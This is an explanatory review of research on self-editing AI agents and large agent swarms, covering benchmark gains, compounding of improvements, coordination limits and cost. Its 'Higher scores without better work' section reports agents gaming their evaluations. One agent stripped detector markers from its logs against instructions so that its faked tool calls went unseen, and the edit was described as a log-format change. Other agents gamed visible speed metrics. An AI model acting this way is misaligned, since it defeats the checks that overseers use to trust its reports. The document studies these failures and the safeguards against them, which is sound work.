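In the Darwin Gödel Machine, getting better at coding can lead to better self-edits because editing its own code is also programming. An agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't necessarily get better at changing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore combine two parts in one editable program, one that does the task and one that edits the program, including itself. The editing part can read earlier versions and their results, and is told how many iterations remain. In the main experiments, it can't change how the system chooses parents or scores agents.

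The new freedom made little difference on coding. Over five runs of 80 iterations, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The table shows the median scores after 100 iterations on unseen tasks in two other areas: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward during the search and raise its body as high as possible in the final test.

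| System | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DGM adapted by hand to each area | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with the first editing part kept fixed | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 overstates what the agent learned about papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. If accepted and rejected papers are about equally common, an agent that guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. The hyperagents' lead over the version adapted by hand is also not statistically significant, but they reached their score without anyone rewriting the instructions for each area. On the robot test, they almost always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted version often found rewards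 that only made it stand tall.

The editing part added a record of every version's scores, with a calculation of whether recent versions were improving, and a file of notes. Both additions helped in both areas. One note recorded that a version had become too harsh on papers and that the next correction had made it accept nearly everything. The note included a suggestion to combine the strengths of two earlier versions.

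### Whether gains compound

A self-editing agent can improve because its edits get better, or because it tries many edits and keeps the good ones. In the second case, the original, unmodified agent could have made the same progress by proposing all the edits.

If each proposed edit has a 5% chance of being an improvement, five improvements take about 100 proposals. If each improvement raises the next edit's chance of success by a fifth, they take about 72. But good edits also get harder to find as the obvious ones run out. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², a system for improving agents that do machine-learning research. In a run of 99 proposed rewrites, it accepted changes at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The gaps between accepted changes didn't shrink. Progress would speed up only if the agent got better at proposing edits faster than good edits got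 harder to find.

In the main AIDE² run, a human-built agent proposed all the rewrites, and the agents it improved never took over that job, so the run doesn't test the compounding that the paper's title implies. In a separate test, an improved agent and the human-built agent each ran three times, making 50 rounds of changes to the same starting agent per run. Their average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 rounds and the human-built one after about 40, but with three runs each, the researchers call the comparison inconclusive.

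*Hyperagents* has the strongest evidence that editing skill can improve. Zhang and colleagues took editing parts that had developed on paper review and robot rewards, froze them, and gave them 50 iterations to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The median gain on unseen solutions was 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the original editing part. Transferring only the editing part produced a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the task part produced 0.100. So the benefit came from the procedure for making edits rather than from knowledge about the earlier tasks.

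Here too the starting agent scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, so some of the gain may come from having learned to fix the format first. A longer test also suggests that the transferred skill helps early progress more than it raises the final score. After 200 iterations in which the editing part could keep changing, hyperagents that started with the transferred version reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

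Several controls help separate compounding from rediscovery of what a skilled engineer would have written.

| Question | Control | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does self-editing beat a fixed editor? | The first agent makes every edit, at equal cost and over several runs | DGM led by 11 points on SWE-bench but cost about twice as much |
| Do improved agents make better edits? | Freeze an early and a late editor and let both improve the same agent | A large gain for hyperagents after 50 iterations, and no clear difference for AIDE² |
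| Does the loop go beyond human designs? | A mature human-built harness with the same model and budget, on unseen tasks | HGM led by one task in 207, and AIDE² matched or beat its human rival on four benchmarks |
| Does progress speed up? | Repeat the frozen-editor test over several generations | None of these studies ran it |

A loop can pass the first two tests and still only rediscover known designs. The first Darwin Gödel Machine agent had a poor editing tool, so giving it a better one probably improved its next edits too. This gain compounds, but it can happen only once, because an agent that starts with a good tool can't gain this way. After 80 iterations, the system scored 50.0%, while OpenHands, a human-built open-source agent, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model.

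AIDE² comes closest to going beyond a human design. It started from a stripped-down agent, and its final version did at least as well as a production agent that engineers had developed over two years. The two were compared on unseen tasks in machine learning, optimisation contests, research code and weather forecasting. The final agent's main advantages were a search that maintains several approaches and prompts typically 7 to 50 times shorter than the starting agent's. The shorter prompts left more of the budget for new attempts. The system found both improvements in eight days, though an engineer could have written them.

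Progress wasn't steady, though. An agent from the middle of the run beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks. Starting the loop from a good human design is another way to measure what it adds. Zhang and colleagues gave hyperagents an existing human-built grader for olympiad mathematics, and 200 iterations raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. For a builder with a mature system, gains of this size are a better guide to what to expect than the jump from 20% to 50%.

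### Higher scores without better work

A self-editing agent can raise its score by changing how the system measures it. The clearest case comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a made-up tool call and result as ordinary text, such as a report that all the tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The researchers asked the system to evolve an agent that didn't do this.

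To detect fake calls, the harness put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, for avoiding imitations and for using tools in every call to the model. After only two edits in its line of descent, one agent got the full 2 points by removing the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer find them. Another agent scored 1.67 without removing the markers, partly by deleting made-up tool calls from the text.

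The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such tricks were more common when agents could see the code. But even with the code hidden, the agents could still edit the log that the detector relied on. Evolved programs exploit their evaluators too, as the section on guided search described, but a self-editing agent may also be able to change the tools used to measure it.

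Agents can also pick up habits that raise their task scores but accomplish nothing useful. An appendix to *SpecBench* (2026) reports on thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly revised code to make it faster or raise its score. In 73.8% of the runs on graphics-chip programs and 46.8% of those on optimisation contests, the score visible to the agent improved but the result on realistic tests did not.

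The AIDE² paper measured metric gaming on 38 combinations of a GPU program and a training job. An agent counted as gaming the metric when its program ran faster in isolation but brought no matching benefit in real training. This happened in 55% of cases for the starting agent, 39% for an agent from the middle of the run and 32% for the final one. The rate for the human-built agent was 39%, only three more cases than the final agent. The drop from 55% to 32% is more convincing, though it also rests on few cases. The search didn't directly reward agents for avoiding this behaviour, but it scored them on data they couldn't see, which may have favoured habits that hold up outside the visible tests.

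One of the final agent's edits also affected its own grading. On one task, the scoring script crashed on every test case if any case failed, so the agent added a patch so that one failure no longer affected the others. This made the score more accurate, but some of the measured improvement may come from the patch. The researchers could have avoided this by fixing the script themselves and regrading every earlier agent. The edit also shows that an agent's code could affect hidden scoring, and the same access could have allowed a dishonest patch.

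### Safeguards

These projects ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and little or no access to the internet. Isolation keeps a faulty or harmful edit from damaging other systems. It doesn't prevent metric gaming, because the agent that removed the markers could do so without leaving its environment. Preventing metric gaming requires keeping the tests, the scorer and the logs they rely on in a separate process that the agent can't write to. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also suggest including a component that agents can't modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest of the system.

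*Hyperagents* also uses held-out tests that neither the task part nor the editing part can access. It notes that this prevents leaks from the test but still allows agents to game the scores used during the search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, o1 saw the hidden tests for the failed task when it proposed an edit. The researchers read the logs and edits and found no sign that agents had copied answers from those tests. The gains on other benchmarks also make it unlikely that copying explains most of the improvement.

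Both systems record every edit, so a reviewer can trace a suspicious jump in score to the change that caused it and restore an earlier version. In the marker case, the edit was described as a move to a more structured log format. A reviewer who read only that description could have missed the problem, so when an agent reaches a perfect score after two edits, someone should read the code and some of the agent's work.

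Review gets harder as edits accumulate. AIDE²'s final agent contains a rule meant to avoid choosing solutions that had done well only by luck, but when the researchers replayed the runs, the rule had never changed a choice. They say it is unclear which parts of the agent improve its performance and which are leftovers. A builder can find out by switching off one part at a time and rerunning the held-out tests, and can then delete any part that makes no difference. This takes more compute, but it leaves less code for a person to check before the agent goes into use.

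## Runs with thousands of agents

OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, used about 100 times as many agents as the largest teams in the controlled experiments. The agents worked on the open question of whether a fluid that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without bound within a finite time. They proved that this can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force.

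### How OpenAI ran the search

The procedure combined search over many attempts with teams that exchange messages, and OpenAI's staff redirected it several times. According to OpenAI, it went as follows:

1. On 1 September 2026, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. They launched groups of agents on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents ran on an internal model that was still in training. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.
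2. Separate groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the motion always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.
3. Other groups worked on easier problems. One was the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a singularity can form even without an outside force.
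4. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler result in their prompts. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.
5. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After some time, they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from every group and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the proof received such prompts.
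6. The proof arrived on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

Keeping the groups apart and occasionally passing ideas between them resembles the use of islands in evolutionary search. But here people decided when to pass ideas and which problem should get more agents.

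The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. Over 88 hours, that is one message every 20 minutes and about 41 tokens a second. These averages are rough because many agents joined after the first launch and may have written faster, while the token count may include other groups that worked on the same problem. At 41 tokens a second, one agent would need about 100 years to write 130 billion tokens.

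Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In an outside estimate, Willison (2026) calculates that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, with Navier–Stokes accounting for about $6.5 million. The estimate leaves out input tokens, and the internal model's actual cost is unknown. Part of the spending on the other problems also belongs in the cost of the proof, since OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after seeing the Euler result.

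### What the run can't separate

The run produced a Lean-checked proof of a major open problem, but it doesn't show that the proof needed 10,000 agents, because several other factors could explain the success.

One is the model, which improved during the run and which OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Another is the staff's choice of problem and prompts, including the hints drawn from other groups. Earlier human work also helped. Quanta Magazine reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already built singularities by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions. The force in their construction was not smooth enough for the prize problem, so the remaining step was to find a force that was.

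A much smaller effort also made progress with this strategy. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with several AI models for most of a year, and by 22 August they had a Lean-verified singularity for the Euler equations with an outside force. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI benefited from the pair's unpublished drafts in Codex. It adds that OpenAI says its researchers and agents never saw the drafts, but that it can't rule out an indirect benefit from de-identified usage data.

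OpenAI reported no smaller control run. The closest is the Euler run, in which 100 agents with this model solved a major open problem in about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. But the Euler problem was easier, and the Navier–Stokes agents started with the Euler solution.

A direct test would give 100 agents the final model, the Euler result and the same hints for 88 hours. At the average rate above, this would cost about $65,000 at public prices. If the 100 agents also found the proof, most of the other 9,900 were unnecessary. If they failed, the number of agents would be a more likely explanation for the original success, though it would take several repeats to rule out chance. Giving 100 agents the full 130 billion tokens would take about a year, so a test at equal cost is hardly practical. OpenAI would have to run 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate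 to find out whether the messages mattered.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Engineering runs are smaller, and their results are easier to examine in detail. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Anthropic used 16 agents to write the compiler mentioned earlier. Anthropic reports that the run took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens of Claude Opus 4.6, at a cost of just under $20,000. The Navier–Stokes work used about 930 times as many output tokens.

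There was no orchestrator. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes into the shared code, and the harness started a new session with an empty context window. Some agents had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

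This worked well while the test suite had hundreds of independent failures, because each agent could fix a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. The extra agents became useful again only because Carlini himself found a way to split the problem. He had most of the kernel's files compiled with GCC, the established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was probably in that selection, and the agent could narrow it down further. Each agent got a different selection, so they found different bugs.

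The finished compiler can build a bootable Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But the programs it produces run less efficiently than those from GCC with all optimisation turned off. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a runnable program, were still faulty. On x86 processors it needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux, because its own code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes, above the 32-kilobyte limit. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried but failed to fix several of these limitations.

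Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment, so the "almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is justified.

Carlini had tried the same project on earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. The harness may also have changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. Still, it suggests that much of the progress came from better models rather than more agents.

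### Cursor's browser and database

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has run swarms of hundreds of agents. In early 2026, one swarm built a web browser from scratch. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, calls the browser a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. Cursor then redesigned the swarm and compared the old and new versions on rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation alone. It gave both versions the same models and time limit, and scored them with tests the agents couldn't see.

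In Cursor's own results, the new swarm did better than the old one with every combination of models. With Grok 4.5, the new swarm passed 80% of the tests in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old one before its second hour because it was getting out of control. The comparison shows that coordination matters a lot when the models stay the same, but it doesn't show that either swarm is a better use of money than a single agent, because it only compares the two swarms.

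In the new design, planners split up the goal and leave all the coding to workers, who do no planning. Lin suspects that the swarm scales well mainly because this division keeps each agent's context small, and less because the agents work in parallel. The same explanation fits much of the evidence on sub-agents.

Ordinary version-control software also became a bottleneck, so Cursor wrote its own. The browser swarm peaked at about 1,000 saved changes per hour and the new one at about 1,000 per second, though these rates don't measure progress. At the new rate, two planners may unknowingly design the same feature in different ways, which Lin calls split-brain design, and workers can build a lot on both designs before anyone notices.

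Cursor also varied which model did which job. Some runs used one model throughout, and others paired a strong planner with cheap workers. Quality was similar in all of them, but costs varied enormously. A simple calculation shows how large the saving can be. Suppose planning takes 10% of the tokens and the workers' model costs a tenth as much per token as the planner's. The mixed swarm then costs

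0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

times as much as a swarm that uses the strong model throughout. If the cheap workers make more mistakes and need three times as many tokens, the figure rises to 0.37. If they need ten times as many, the saving disappears. Lyu and colleagues found that cheaper sub-agents lowered scores when they wrote parts of programs. Cursor's workers may have done better because the planners gave them narrower tasks.

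### Coordination gets harder with size

Anthropic measured coordination by giving swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. Larger swarms merged a smaller share of their proposed changes into the shared code. The share fell steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them.

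Agents running newer models merged most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so mainly by staying out of each other's files, while Sonnet 5 agents also worked on shared ones. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Every swarm produced a bad game, with an inscrutable interface and a steep learning curve, so a high merge rate didn't mean a good game. The agents also had no test suite that could measure whether a game was fun.

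Many copies of one model can also fail together by making the same choice. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their separate lines of work the same name. A thousand copies that all send too many requests can stop a whole system, though one agent doing so would only be a nuisance. In another experiment, agents competing for space in a queue with limited capacity flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

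### Speed or intelligence

OpenAI's result led to speculation about what a million agents could do. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that more agents mostly help by solving many problems faster, but that on harder problems the gains from adding agents shrink quickly and may stop altogether.

Naam compares results from multi-agent experiments with the assumptions behind forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. He measures each curve in units of its own gain from one to ten agents. The experimental curves are far below the forecasters' at 100 agents, and the gap reaches orders of magnitude when he extrapolates both to a billion. He also notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 60%. This is weaker evidence, because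 the supply of computers may have limited the number of experiments, and better experiments could be worth more than additional ones.

The kind of task determines how quickly the gains shrink. The table shows three simple cases. In the first, independent agents produce results with normally distributed scores, and the user keeps the best result. In the second, each independent agent has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, and the user can identify a solution with an exact check. In the third, agents share a job, 5% of which must be done in sequence.

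| Agents | Best score (standard deviations above average) | Chance of solving the rare problem | Speed-up on the shared job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.001% | 6.9 times |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.01% | 16.8 times |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1% | 20 times |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 63% | 20 times |

The first case supports Naam, since even a billion agents would raise the best score by only about 6.1 standard deviations, four times the gain from the first ten. The second case doesn't support him, because the chance of success rises almost in proportion to the number of agents until that chance is high. Proofs of famous conjectures may be an example of the second case, since a proof checker can reject any number of wrong attempts.

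The third case follows Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that has to be done in sequence limits the total speed-up. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* explains that the limit is 1 divided by that part's share of the job. If the share is 5%, the job can run at most 20 times faster, however many agents are added.

Naam's distinction is also less clear than it seems. In principle, one agent could make a million attempts one after another, so solving the rare problem with a million agents counts as a gain in speed. But if each attempt takes 88 hours, one agent would need about 10,000 years, which is much the same as never solving the problem for anyone who wants the answer.

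### Naam's argument and the measured teams

Naam's argument is about agents that work together, so the team experiments are the better test, and their results are mixed. Park and colleagues found that three communicating agents matched 13 independent ones, and five matched 33. They suggest that the gains compound with scale, the opposite of what Naam expects.

But extending this trend gives absurd results. On a power law through those two points, 10,000 communicating agents would match about 35 million independent ones, and a million would match about 150 billion. The data cover only teams of up to five, and the figure of 33 is uncertain.

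The evidence from larger teams favours Naam. Wang and colleagues found that one team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks compared. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes another study, in which average accuracy was highest with 16 agents and fell in larger groups. Both results depend on the models, the tasks and the way the agents communicated, so they may not hold for every large team. A builder can also avoid the problem by splitting a large team into smaller groups, as OpenAI did.

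Current evidence supports Naam's claim for large groups of identical agents working on the same problem, but not for small teams on tasks with several stages, where sharing a breakthrough clearly raised the success rate at a fixed budget. Naam accepts that he has less experimental data than he would like and that better ways to divide problems could change his conclusion.

Others expect the gains to continue. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that most economically relevant tasks can be split into parts that need little shared context, though it calls the exact share an open problem. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive as a society of agents that can do more than any one model. They point to single cells joining into larger organisms and people building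 up shared cultures. These examples show that groups can gain new abilities, but those groups had a very long time to develop ways of working together. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the question matters much while the underlying models keep improving so quickly.

### What a million agents would need

Extending any of these curves to a million agents assumes that a million useful things can be done at once. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, in which a step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. Suppose a project has 10,000 equally long steps, and the longest chain of dependent steps is 100 steps long. The project then takes at least as long as those 100 steps, so adding agents can't make it more than 100 times faster than using one. Extra agents can try several versions of each step, which may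 improve the result but doesn't shorten the chain.

The agents would also have to think differently from one another. With the correlation of 0.1 from the earlier voting example, a million votes are hardly better than a thousand. Adding agents doesn't lower the correlation, but varying their prompts, starting points and models can.

Findings would have to reach the agents that need them without overloading the others. If the 2.7 million Navier–Stokes messages had averaged 100 tokens and every agent had read them all, each agent would have read 270 million tokens, about 20 times as many as it wrote. With a million agents sending messages at the same rate, each would have to read 27 billion tokens. A very large swarm therefore needs to filter and summarise messages, though any filter can drop an important one.

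*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) builds these limits into a model of economic growth. In standard models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for dividing and combining it. That technology includes agent teams, simulators that allow parallel tests, and faster chips for experiments that must run in sequence.

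If this technology improves as fast as research effort grows, the standard forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell expects machine researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share every log, but he considers this a large one-time gain. Anthropic's results on merged changes suggest that newer models are getting better at coordination. Naam's curves and those of Park and colleagues can't show such a trend because they come from a few models at one time.

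Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling is rising. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period, such as training a small language model more efficiently, then repeating the test with better coordination tools. The group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work would show how many agents the tools can support. Wang and colleagues' experiments are close to this design but stop at 100 agents, so a forecast for a million has to extrapolate from them by a factor of 10,000.
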